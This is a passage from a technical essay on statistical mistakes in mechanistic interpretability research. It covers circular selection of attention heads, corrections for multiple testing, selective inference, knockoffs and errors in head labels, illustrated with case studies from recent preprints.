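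Selection can create a false result even when the selected region is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested those voxels for a difference between A and B. The test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection favoured voxels where noise had raised the response to A.

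Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found the same fault in studies that linked brain activity to personality. They estimated that noise in the two measures should keep the observed correlation below about 0.74, yet many published correlations were higher. Of the 53 research teams that answered their survey, 28 had selected voxels by their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels. Critics replied that the correlations were typically inflated by only about 0.12.

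### The "Bloom filter" heads

*The Anxiety of Influence*, a single-author preprint from February 2026, includes a clear case of circular testing alongside much better evidence. The author studied the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and hypothesized that a few of them act something like a Bloom filter for tokens that have already appeared in the text. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't.

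The author measured each head on 100 sets of sentences. In one sentence, for example, "doctor" appears twice, while a matched sentence has no such repetition. A head's *selectivity* is its average attention from a repeated word to that word's first occurrence, divided by its average attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. The author chose four heads as the group, with selectivities of 146, 74, 53 and 51.

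The author then ran a permutation test on the group's mean selectivity. None of 10,000 random groups of four heads reached a mean of 79, which gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴. (The four published values average 81, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

The test was almost certain to give this result because these were the four most selective heads in the network. Swapping any of them for another head would lower the mean, so they have the highest mean of all C(144, 4) = 17,178,876 possible groups of four. Unless there are ties, the exact p-value is therefore 1/17,178,876, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whatever the data. Ten thousand random draws had only about a 0.06% chance of including the top group.

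The preprint also reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. If four heads outrank all 140 others, that test's exact one-sided p-value is again fixed at 1/17,178,876.

The reported effect size is a Cohen's *d* of 12.5, which means the average selectivities of the two sets of heads are 12.5 standard deviations apart. Selection inflates this number as well. Taking the top four of 144 random values from a bell curve would typically give a *d* of about 2.5. The reported value is far larger, so it clearly needs a further explanation.

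Three checks could have gone against the hypothesis, but all supported it. The best evidence is the gap in the ranking between the fourth head, which has a selectivity of 51 (95% interval 42 to 61), and the fifth, which has a selectivity of 2.7. Noise in the sentences can't account for a gap that size, and any reasonable cut-off would give the same four heads. An untrained network of the same design had no such heads, so the behaviour comes from training. On 761 passages of natural text, the four heads had selectivities of 15 to 54, compared with an average of 0.6 for other heads in the same layers.

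One of the author's own controls counted against one of the four heads, head 0 in layer 3. In an earlier experiment, the head had seemed to make more false detections as the number of different tokens grew, as a Bloom filter would, but the texts had also been getting longer. When the author fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head responded to every new token as if it were a repeat, even when the earlier text contained only five different tokens. Ordinary heads did the same, so the author reclassified head 0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general.

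The three remaining heads are still the top three, so the permutation test's exact p-value would be 1/487,344, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is 35 times larger than the p-value with the misclassified head included, so correcting the mistake would have made the evidence for enrichment look weaker.

Two of the three survivors did very well on the fixed-length control, with false detections on at most 4% of new tokens. The case for the third, head 11 in layer 1, is weaker. Its false-detection rate was 63% with five different tokens, 97% with 20 and 100% from 50 upwards. The preprint reports that the Bloom filter formula fits this curve perfectly (R² = 1.0). But the formula has two adjustable parameters, and only two of the five points are below 100%, so a near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the formula describes this head.

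### Scores that share an ingredient

Selecting heads by one score and testing them on another doesn't guarantee that the two scores are independent. The three surviving heads rank first, second and fourth in the network on a "duplicate-token" score. Three random heads would all rank in the top four with probability 8 × 10⁻⁶, but both scores rise when a head attends to an earlier copy of the current token, so they were bound to agree somewhat. The author rightly concludes that these heads were already known and only the description of them is new.

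*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) treats the failure to separate new findings from known ones as a form of circularity. Rubinov estimates that it affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

In the abstract of their paper on conflicts between prompts and learned facts, Pandere and colleagues cite "five independent methods" that all point to the same conclusion. Two of the methods, path patching and ablation, measure what happens when a researcher changes a head's activity. But they had used their first method, a saliency score, to choose which heads to patch and ablate. They acknowledge, though only in an appendix, that the overlap between these sets of heads "is not independent evidence".

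As a better check, they computed a separate index of whether each head pushes the model towards the prompt's answer or the learned one. Its direction matched the saliency score for 55 of 60 heads, when about 30 would match by chance. This is real support, but weaker than 60 independent trials would provide, because both measures concern the same pair of answers and the 60 include heads from the original and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which share many important heads.

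Their ablation results are also informative, because choosing heads by saliency score didn't guarantee them. Suppressing the five selected "context" heads made all six models follow the prompt less often, by 10 to 83 percentage points. In every model, the drop was larger than for any of ten random sets of heads from the later layers. With ten controls, each p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

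Noise alone can also make the selection score and the tested score dependent. Suppose a researcher selects heads with a high total score on prose and code, then tests whether they score higher on prose than on code. If she used 1,000 prose prompts and only 50 code prompts, the code averages are much noisier, so the heads with the highest totals will tend to be those whose code averages are too high by chance. This biases the test towards finding a preference for code. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same bias in brain data when one condition has more measurements than another.

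Selecting by score can also distort before-and-after comparisons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, then split the neurons by their initial activity. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will probably have a higher second one. A researcher who groups heads by their scores from before fine-tuning, then compares how each group's scores changed, could make the same mistake.

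### Repeating the selection in every shuffle

A permutation test can account for selection if every shuffle repeats the whole selection procedure. For the Bloom filter heads, the author could have shuffled which word positions counted as "repeated", using the same shuffle for all heads. Each shuffle would give 144 new selectivities, and the mean of the *highest four* would go into the comparison distribution. The mean of the real top four would then be compared with the means of other top fours rather than those of random groups.

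Suppose the scores of all 144 heads were pure noise. The top five would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The ordinary permutation test would compare this with random groups of five, which average about zero, and its exact p-value would be 1/481,008,528. The corrected test would compare it with other top-five averages, also around 2.2, and its p-value could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

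The four Bloom filter heads would almost certainly pass the corrected test, but a small p-value wouldn't show that all four belong in the group. The test's null hypothesis is that *no* head responds to repetition, and one strongly selective head could be enough to reject it.

The computing time depends on the selection method. Relabelling stored attention scores takes seconds, while repeating a full circuit search for each of 1,000 shuffles may be impractical. Shortcuts that reuse part of the original selection bring the bias back. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise insist that in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out different parts of the data, the selection must be redone for every part held out.

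### Clusters and selective inference

Clustering algorithms create groups that differ even when the data contain no real groups. Suppose the 144 copying scores all came from one bell curve and an algorithm split them at the middle. The means of the two halves would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a standard *t*-test would give *t* ≈ 16, with an extremely small p-value.

A second dataset doesn't solve this problem, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) illustrates why. After clustering the first dataset, the researcher has to assign the new observations to clusters, for instance by finding their nearest neighbours in the first dataset. That assignment uses the new observations' own values, so it divides the second dataset in the same place as the first.

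With heads, a researcher can avoid this step by splitting the prompts instead of the heads. She keeps each head in its cluster and measures its score again on new prompts. But if heads differ along a smooth range, the high half will still score higher than the low half on the new prompts. The difference is real, yet it isn't evidence of two distinct types of head.

Gao and colleagues' solution is *selective inference*, which calculates the p-value only among datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose a researcher reports a score only if it exceeds 2, and under the null hypothesis scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If she reports a score of 2.1, the ordinary p-value is 0.018, the chance that any score exceeds 2.1. But she only reports scores above 2, and under the null hypothesis 79% of those also exceed 2.1, so the selective p-value is 0.79.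 A score of 4 would still be significant, with a selective p-value of 0.0014.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote in 2009 that methods for modelling the effect of selection had yet to be developed. Gao's team calculates exact p-values for many common forms of hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar observations. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to one feature at a time. This is closer to what an interpretability researcher would need to cluster heads on several scores and then test whether the clusters differ in copying.

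*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) applies selective inference to a transformer that classifies brain scans. It tests whether the average brightness of the pixels with the highest attention differs from that of the rest of the image. On a scan without a tumour, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000, and the selective test gave 0.801. On a scan with a tumour, both gave 0.000.

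To get the selective p-value, the method varies the image along a single line, in the direction that changes the brightness difference. It runs the model at many points on that line to find where the model would attend to exactly the same pixels as in the original image, and uses only those parts of the line to calculate the p-value. The method assumes that the pixel noise is normally distributed, with a spread known or estimated from other data.

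Shiraishi and colleagues test regions of an image rather than groups of heads. Adapting their method to heads would require a realistic model of the noise in head scores, which could be hard to build for a ratio like selectivity. Repeating the selection in every shuffle requires fewer assumptions and is probably the better choice when the selection takes little compute.

### What a held-out split can't remove

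The most common remedy is to select heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. In the October 2026 preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang did this with GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang split 200 such prompts evenly into discovery and held-out sets before measuring any head.

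She zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The heads ranked nearly the same on the discovery and held-out prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts had an average effect of 0.412 on the held-out prompts, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads, so both p-values were 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

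This test could have failed, unlike the one on the Bloom filter heads. If the discovery ranking had been noise, the five heads would have done no better than random ones on new prompts. But once we know the ranking is stable, the p-value adds little, because in any network whose heads reliably differ, the top five on one half of the prompts will beat random heads on the other half.

A stable effect may still have nothing to do with copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, whereas *The Anxiety of Influence* places the same model's induction heads in layers 5 to 11. Zeroing an early head might disrupt all later computation, so Huang compared each head's effect on copying with its effect on arithmetic. The difference was larger for the selected heads than for random ones, but not significantly so (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang had chosen the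 selected heads for their large effects on copying, which gave them some advantage in this comparison and makes the negative result more informative.

A held-out split removes chance effects of particular prompts, but not confounds in the head or the measurement, which are present in both halves. Huang found an example in existing code that was supposed to zero one head but did so after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs. The resulting effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods' top fives had no heads in common. Splitting the prompts would not have exposed the error because it would have affected both halves.

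The misclassified Bloom filter head also passed a test on new text. Its selectivity on natural text was 15, over nearly 36,000 pairs of repeated tokens. The head did prefer repeated tokens, but the interpretation was wrong. The author discovered this only by measuring how the head behaves when there is no earlier copy to find.

The author also ablated the four heads as a group, which is another independent measurement. Replacing their outputs with their averages raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them. So although the heads' attention singles out repeated tokens, the model depends on their output at least as much when nothing repeats.

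## What if many groups, properties or thresholds were tried?

The p-value of 0.014 assumes that the researcher tested one group for one property. Suppose her method produces 8 groups of five heads, and she tests each group for 10 properties, each found in 18 of the network's heads. If no group is enriched, each of the 80 tests still has a 1.4% chance of finding three or more heads with the property. She should expect 80 × 0.0142 = 1.1 false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − (1 − 0.0142)⁸⁰ = 68%. A paper that reported only the test with the lowest p-value could look just like the worked example.

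In practice the tests are related, for instance because two of the properties are versions of the same score. The expected number of false findings is still 1.1, but related tests tend to produce false findings together, so the chance of at least one is usually lower than 68%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. This keeps the chance of *any* false finding at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. With 80 tests, the corrected p-value for three heads out of five is 1. Four out of five narrowly fails, at 0.066, and only five out of five passes.

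Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on down to 1.
3. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

Suppose the researcher had planned to test one group for only four properties, and found them in 4, 3, 3 and 2 of its heads respectively. The p-values are 0.0008, 0.0142, 0.0142 and 0.118. The Bonferroni correction raises the two middle values to 0.057, so only the first result is significant. The Holm correction raises them to 0.043, so the first three results are significant.

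### Why small groups make the corrections too strict

With 80 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05/80 = 0.000625. In a group of five, only a count of five out of five meets this threshold. Its p-value is 0.000018, so the chance of any false finding across all 80 tests is about 0.14%, rather than the 5% that Bonferroni allows.

Some tests can't produce a false finding because their smallest possible p-value is too large to be significant after the correction. If 40 of the 80 tests were on groups of two heads, for example, their smallest possible p-value would be 0.015. Tarone's version of Bonferroni doesn't count such tests, so it corrects for 40 tests instead of 80, and four heads out of five becomes significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.033. This is legitimate because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the size of the group and the number of heads with the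 property, not on which heads are in the group. It would not be legitimate to leave out tests because their results were disappointing.

The same minimum p-value limits how many groups, properties or thresholds a researcher can try. After about 2,800 tests, even a group in which all five components have the property would not be significant under the Bonferroni correction.

### The maximum-statistic method

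Westfall and Young's permutation method takes the relationships between tests into account. It uses shuffles to find out how small the *smallest* of the 80 p-values tends to be by chance:

1. Give each head a row containing its ten property labels.
2. Shuffle the rows among the heads, keeping each row intact and leaving the groups as they are.
3. Recompute all 80 p-values and keep only the smallest.
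4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R shuffles.
5. For each real p-value, count the shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below it. If there are b of them, the corrected p-value is (b + 1) / (R + 1).

In this example, every group has the same size and every property is equally common, so the largest count has the smallest p-value. The method then amounts to comparing each real count with the maximum count in each shuffle, hence its name. The researcher can also match on layer by shuffling the rows only within layers.

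Keeping the rows intact preserves the relationships between properties. Suppose the ten properties are really two, each measured in five nearly identical ways, so only 16 tests are distinct. The corrected p-value for four heads out of five would be about 0.013, compared with 0.066 under Bonferroni. Three out of five would still not be significant, at about 0.2.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) proved in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* that the procedure's cut-off approaches the best single cut-off as the number of tests grows. The best cut-off is the one a researcher would choose if she knew exactly how the tests were related. The proof requires that tests are related only within fairly small blocks and that few of the effects are real.

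The method also suits small groups, whose p-values can take only a few values. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) points out that it doesn't need p-values to be uniform under the null hypothesis (if they were uniform, a p-value below 0.05 would turn up exactly 5% of the time). A test that can never give a small p-value never produces the smallest one, so it doesn't affect the correction. Each shuffle also covers all 80 tests, so the smallest possible corrected p-value with R shuffles is 1/(R + 1), whereas correcting 80 separate permutation tests by Bonferroni gives 80/(R + 1).

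The shuffles simulate a network in which no group is enriched for any property. If some groups really are enriched, the p-values for the others must still have the same distribution as in that network. This condition, called subset pivotality, needs checking. Meinshausen and colleagues show that it holds when many variables are each tested against one outcome, which corresponds to testing one group for many properties. It's less clear whether it holds for eight groups, because if one group is enriched for copying heads, fewer are left for the others.

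### Benjamini–Hochberg

The methods above limit the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of findings that are false, where a study with no findings counts as zero:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank r a limit of 0.05 × r/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
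4. Count that result and every result ranked before it as a finding.

Suppose the researcher tests one group for all ten properties:

| Rank | Heads with the property | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0142 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0142 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.118 | 0.020 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 0.492 | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.040 to 0.050 |

Rank 3 is the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so there are three findings, even though the p-value at rank 2 is above its own limit. Holm's method would give only one, because the p-value at rank 2 is too large once multiplied by nine.

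The basic guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. It may not hold in other settings, including the regression problems that Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) study in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For the ten tests in the example, this sum is 2.93, and one finding remains.

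A false discovery rate means little for three findings, because it is an average over many studies and any particular finding could be the false one. A researcher can also accidentally loosen the criterion by adding a few properties that the group is already known to have, because each sure success raises the p-value limit for the doubtful results.

For a few groups and a few related properties, the maximum-statistic method is the best choice, and Holm is the fallback if every shuffle would require new ablations. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a screen of thousands of features, where a researcher can tolerate 5% of leads being false and Bonferroni would discard most of the real effects.

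Permutation p-values have a minimum, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't remove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for subject–verb agreement from five Pythia models, using nouns of different frequencies, and tested whether each circuit worked best on the frequency band it came from. There were only 216 ways to reassign the circuits' labels, so no p-value could be below 1/216. One model reached that minimum, with an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, and the correction multiplied its p-value by five to give 0.023. If they had tested 11 models and only this one had a low p-value, its corrected p-value would have been 0.051.

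### Choices that don't look like tests

The 80 tests are easy to list, but a researcher also chooses the threshold for the label, the score behind it, the range of layers, the set of prompts and the settings of any clustering algorithm. Even if each choice is reasonable, readers can't correct for all the tests she ran if she tries several versions and reports only one. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because she may stop adjusting the settings once the results look sensible.

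Trying many thresholds can produce more false positives, even with one group and one property. Suppose a researcher tries every cut-off that would label between 7 and 36 of the 144 heads as copying heads, and reports the one with the smallest p-value. If the scores are unrelated to the group, a fixed cut-off that labels 18 heads gives a significant result 1.4% of the time, while the best of the 30 cut-offs does so 7.8% of the time. Trying a second, unrelated score in the same way raises this to 15%.

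A researcher who tried 30 cut-offs can correct for the search by repeating it on every permutation. She shuffles the scores among the heads, applies all 30 cut-offs to each shuffle, and keeps the smallest p-value from each. Suppose the smallest p-value in the real data was 0.014, at the cut-off that labels 18 heads. A shuffle gives a p-value at least that small if the group contains three of the top 18 heads or four of the top 36. This happens in 2.4% of shuffles, so the corrected p-value is 0.024. Bonferroni would give 0.43, because it does not account for how similar the 30 tests are.

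The same approach works for scores, layer ranges, prompt sets and clustering settings, as long as every shuffle repeats everything the researcher tried. If those choices also affected which heads entered the group, each shuffle must repeat the selection too, as with circular selection. But a script can repeat only the choices written into it, which leaves out informal decisions such as dropping a prompt set after looking at a plot.

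Researchers can deal with those unrecorded decisions through preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results, so readers can tell which analyses they had committed to. Alternatively, they can run every defensible combination of settings, each called a *specification*, and report all the results. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. It shows whether a conclusion depends on one particular combination.

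### How much do the choices matter for circuits?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that identifies indirect objects while varying seven settings: the search objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts used for comparison, the evaluation metric, the size cut-off, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 specifications, but the runs using one search objective crashed, which left 15,840. More than half of those returned no circuit under the paper's size rule, so 7,561 remained.

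A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file with a regulator, giving the circuit's size and whether it was mostly in early, middle or late layers. Two specifications produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next, from 28.5%, described a small one in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

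Mahale then checked how often specifications disagreed when they had one thing in common:

| What the two specifications share | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Size cut-off rule | 70.7% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Actual size of the circuit | 27.5% |

The last row qualifies the headline result, because much of the disagreement comes from comparing tiny circuits with huge ones. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the statements mention size. Even when the statement gave only the location and the circuits were the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. That matters for enrichment claims because the layers a group comes from can determine most of its enrichment, as they did in the worked example.

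Another reason to be cautious about the 73.2% figure is that a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on only about half of the prompts. Disagreement between circuits that barely work is weak evidence about whether two good ones would disagree. The study also covers only one model and one task.

Mahale fixed his decision rules before the main run, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of deviations. Preregistration required him to report one planned comparison that turned out to be unfair. Across all specifications, random circuits with the same sizes as the discovered ones disagreed less often (67.7% against 73.2%), which made circuit discovery look worse than chance. This happened because large random circuits touch every part of the network and so all produce the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, random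 ones disagreed more often (42.3% against 27.5%). Mahale reported both results.

He also declined to calculate a p-value across specifications, because they are a designed grid and not an independent sample. Likewise, in an enrichment test, significant results from 60 of 80 specifications are not 60 separate pieces of evidence, because all of them use the same network.

### Agreement beneath the variation

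Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the input. Their copying circuits had different connections but worked about equally well. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from repeated searches on the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the search itself.

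They also tested whether the connections found in only one condition did something specific to that condition. They started with the connections that appeared in all five frequency conditions, added the condition-specific ones, and measured the gain in accuracy. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. Connections that carried out a computation specific to rare words, for example, should have helped much less on common words.

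A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect separate mechanisms. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The same analysis detected the separation in all six, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

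The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every copying circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, while many of Mahale's circuits performed poorly. Different searches may find the same mechanism when their circuits work, even if the connections differ.

Bayat Makou's team also tested whether induction heads were unusually common among the heads in the shared core, and reported results for two definitions of an induction head. When they labelled heads with a threshold on an induction score, the enrichment was significant in the three largest models. When they instead required attention from the final position to the correct answer, it was significant in four of the five. The overall conclusion holds under both definitions, but the result for Pythia-160m changes. They also disclosed how many tests they ran, including 160 on the circuits'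 performance, of which 38 were significant after correction.

The choice of ablation method had a similar effect on the agreement result for Pythia-410m. The advantage shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 0.2 when removed activity was set to zero, and was no longer significant. A direct comparison of the two ablation methods found no significant difference (p = 0.22), so the smaller advantage isn't enough to conclude that the first result was an artefact.

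### Knockoffs for thousands of features

Sparse autoencoders make thousands of tests possible. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for features that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. It measured the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences.

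To limit false discoveries, he used *knockoffs*, which are synthetic decoys:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff with the same correlations with the other features, without using the positive or negative labels.
2. Train one classifier on the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest cut-off t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, the target false discovery rate.
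5. Select the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative W values estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a cut-off of 0.158, so at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar claims in his introduction that he doesn't need to assume normality, but he generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution with estimated correlations. A normal distribution fits sparse features poorly, because they are zero most of the time. One of his top ten features was active on only 5% of sentences. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%.

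He also overstates two conclusions. He suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 features are false positives, but the 10% is an average over repeated studies and doesn't limit the share in this one. He also treats the other 75% of features as noise, but missing the cut-off doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. A selected feature, in turn, may predict sentiment without the model using it.

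Knockoffs would be nearly useless for a handful of heads. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) gives an equivalent form of the selection rule, in which at least (k + 1)/(1 + q) of the k features with the largest absolute W must have a positive W. For k = 5 and q = 0.1, the minimum is 5.45, which five heads can't meet. At that q, the rule can't select anything until k reaches 10, and then all ten must have a positive W. At q = 0.05, k must reach 20, which is more than the total number of copying heads in the invented network.

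The original paper, *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014), also describes a version without the added 1, which could select five heads. But that version has a weaker guarantee. It divides the number of false selections by the sum of the total number of selections and 1/q, and keeps the expected value of this ratio at or below q. At q = 0.1, a method that always selected one head and was always wrong would meet this guarantee, because its ratio would be 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, which is below 0.1.

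Luo and colleagues call this problem the threshold phenomenon. In a simulation with 1,000 variables, ten of which had real effects, knockoffs found more of the ten than Benjamini–Hochberg when q was 0.2 but failed at stricter levels. Their calibrated version adds a fallback test for each variable that knockoffs miss, and it did better than both methods. This version would be a more realistic option for heads, though most of the paper assumes a linear model with normally distributed noise and at least twice as many observations as variables.

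In that setting the observations would be prompts, and the method would identify heads whose activity helps to predict some outcome. That could be a reasonable way to label the 144 heads, but the researcher would still need a hypergeometric or permutation test to check whether the labelled heads were unusually common in her group of five.

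## Can the property labels be trusted?

Every test so far assumes that the 18 copying labels are correct, but a labelling method will miss some heads that copy and flag some that don't. These errors can hide enrichment or create a false appearance of it, depending on where in the network they occur.

### Errors spread evenly through the network

Suppose copying heads really make up 60% of the group and 12.5% of the network. The labelling method catches 80% of copying heads and wrongly flags 10% of the others, wherever they are. On average, the researcher would then see these rates:

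- in the group: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%
- in the network: 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 19%

The enrichment ratio falls from 4.8 to 2.8, mainly because the baseline rate rises. Most heads don't copy, so even a 10% error rate among them produces many false labels. About 13 of the 27 labels would be false.

Errors like these make real enrichment harder to detect, but they don't produce false findings. If copying were equally common inside and outside the group, the copying label would also be equally common in both, and the hypergeometric test would still be valid.

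A researcher who knows the error rates can estimate the true rate as (observed rate − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of copying heads that the method catches and f is the share of other heads that it flags. When the property is rare, a small error in f can change the result greatly. If the method labels 18 of 144 heads as copying, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the corrected estimate is that only about five heads copy, and the corrected enrichment ratio is 20. If f were 0.12, the corrected ratio would be 96.

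### Errors concentrated in a few layers

Now suppose the group isn't enriched at all, and 12.5% of heads copy in every layer. The method still labels 80% of these heads as copying, but it also mislabels 50% of the heads that don't copy in layers 5 and 6, compared with 10% in other layers. The expected share of labelled heads is 54% in the group and 25% in the whole network, so the enrichment ratio is 2.2 entirely because of labelling errors.

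Layer matching removes this artefact because the other heads in layers 5 and 6 have the same inflated rate. It doesn't help if labelling errors within a layer depend on something that also affects which heads are selected, such as how sharply a head focuses its attention.

Luger and colleagues describe a label whose errors depend on the layer. Their induction score for heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, counts only exact repeats of a token. Induction heads in early layers often match exact repeats, but many in the middle layers match more loosely. One attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Others match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The score doesn't track this "fuzzy" induction because no token repeats.

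Suppose induction heads are equally common in the early and late halves of a network, but the score detects 90% of them in the early half and only 30% in the late half. A random group from the early half would then look enriched for induction by a factor of 1.5 relative to the whole network.

### Ties and cut-offs

A rule that labels the top 18 heads as copying heads is ambiguous when heads tie at the cutoff. Suppose 10 heads clearly qualify and 20 tie for the remaining 8 places, and the group has one head among the 10 and two among the 20. If the program breaks ties at random, the group ends up with one copying head about 35% of the time (p = 0.492), two 51% of the time (p = 0.118) and three 15% of the time (p = 0.014).

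A fixed rule for breaking ties selects the same heads every time, which hides that the choice between tied heads is arbitrary. Programs usually number heads layer by layer, so a rule that favours low numbers also favours tied heads from the earliest layers.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu compared two transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof, each with 1,024 heads. One was ordinary, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They extracted circuits from both and scored each head by how many of the circuit's connections it carried, and many heads tied as a result.

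In the comparison mentioned earlier, the two models' top-ten sets shared roughly eight heads on prompts that both models solved (an average Jaccard index of 0.666) when ties were broken in numerical order. When ties were broken at random, the sets shared about half a head on average. The circuits and the scores were the same in both cases.

A significance test didn't expose the problem because it took the top-ten sets as given, just as a hypergeometric test takes the labels as given. Random sets drawn from the 31 heads that appeared in any top ten had an average index of 0.199, so 0.666 looked highly significant (p < 0.001).

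Sheng and Fu also tried a score based on individual weights, which produced no ties at the cut-off. For models from a different training run, the average index across nine tasks was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random sets. We would get the same 0.00585 if the models shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

The original score did contain some information. Across the nine tasks, 31 of its 90 selections in the ordinary model and 46 of 90 in the sparse model were among the 100 heads whose ablation had the largest effect. Random selection would give about nine. But the selected heads were concentrated in particular layers, and the random baseline wasn't matched by layer.

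A cut-off can change a conclusion even without ties. For another kind of circuit, Sheng and Fu kept the smallest set of components that stayed within a limit on prediction loss, then compared models with three training histories. Models that started with a full curriculum had the largest circuits at the strictest limit, but models that started with only single-rule proofs had the largest circuits at all four looser limits.

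### Labels that depend on the prompts

Researchers often choose a task, find the attention heads that matter for it, and name them after the task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice, partly because the attention scores behind the names depend on the input and may not be robust. A head that copies tokens when the input is a list of repeated random tokens may do something else in ordinary text.

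Luger and colleagues studied how several heads in Haiku 3.5 behave on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found that one of them helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two parts of a year. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head did this strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They hadn't noticed this limit from individual examples.

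Another head was named "answer selection" for its behaviour on multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in broad text were multiple-choice questions. Luger's team thinks the head more generally helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what is about to be mentioned, but they aren't fully convinced.

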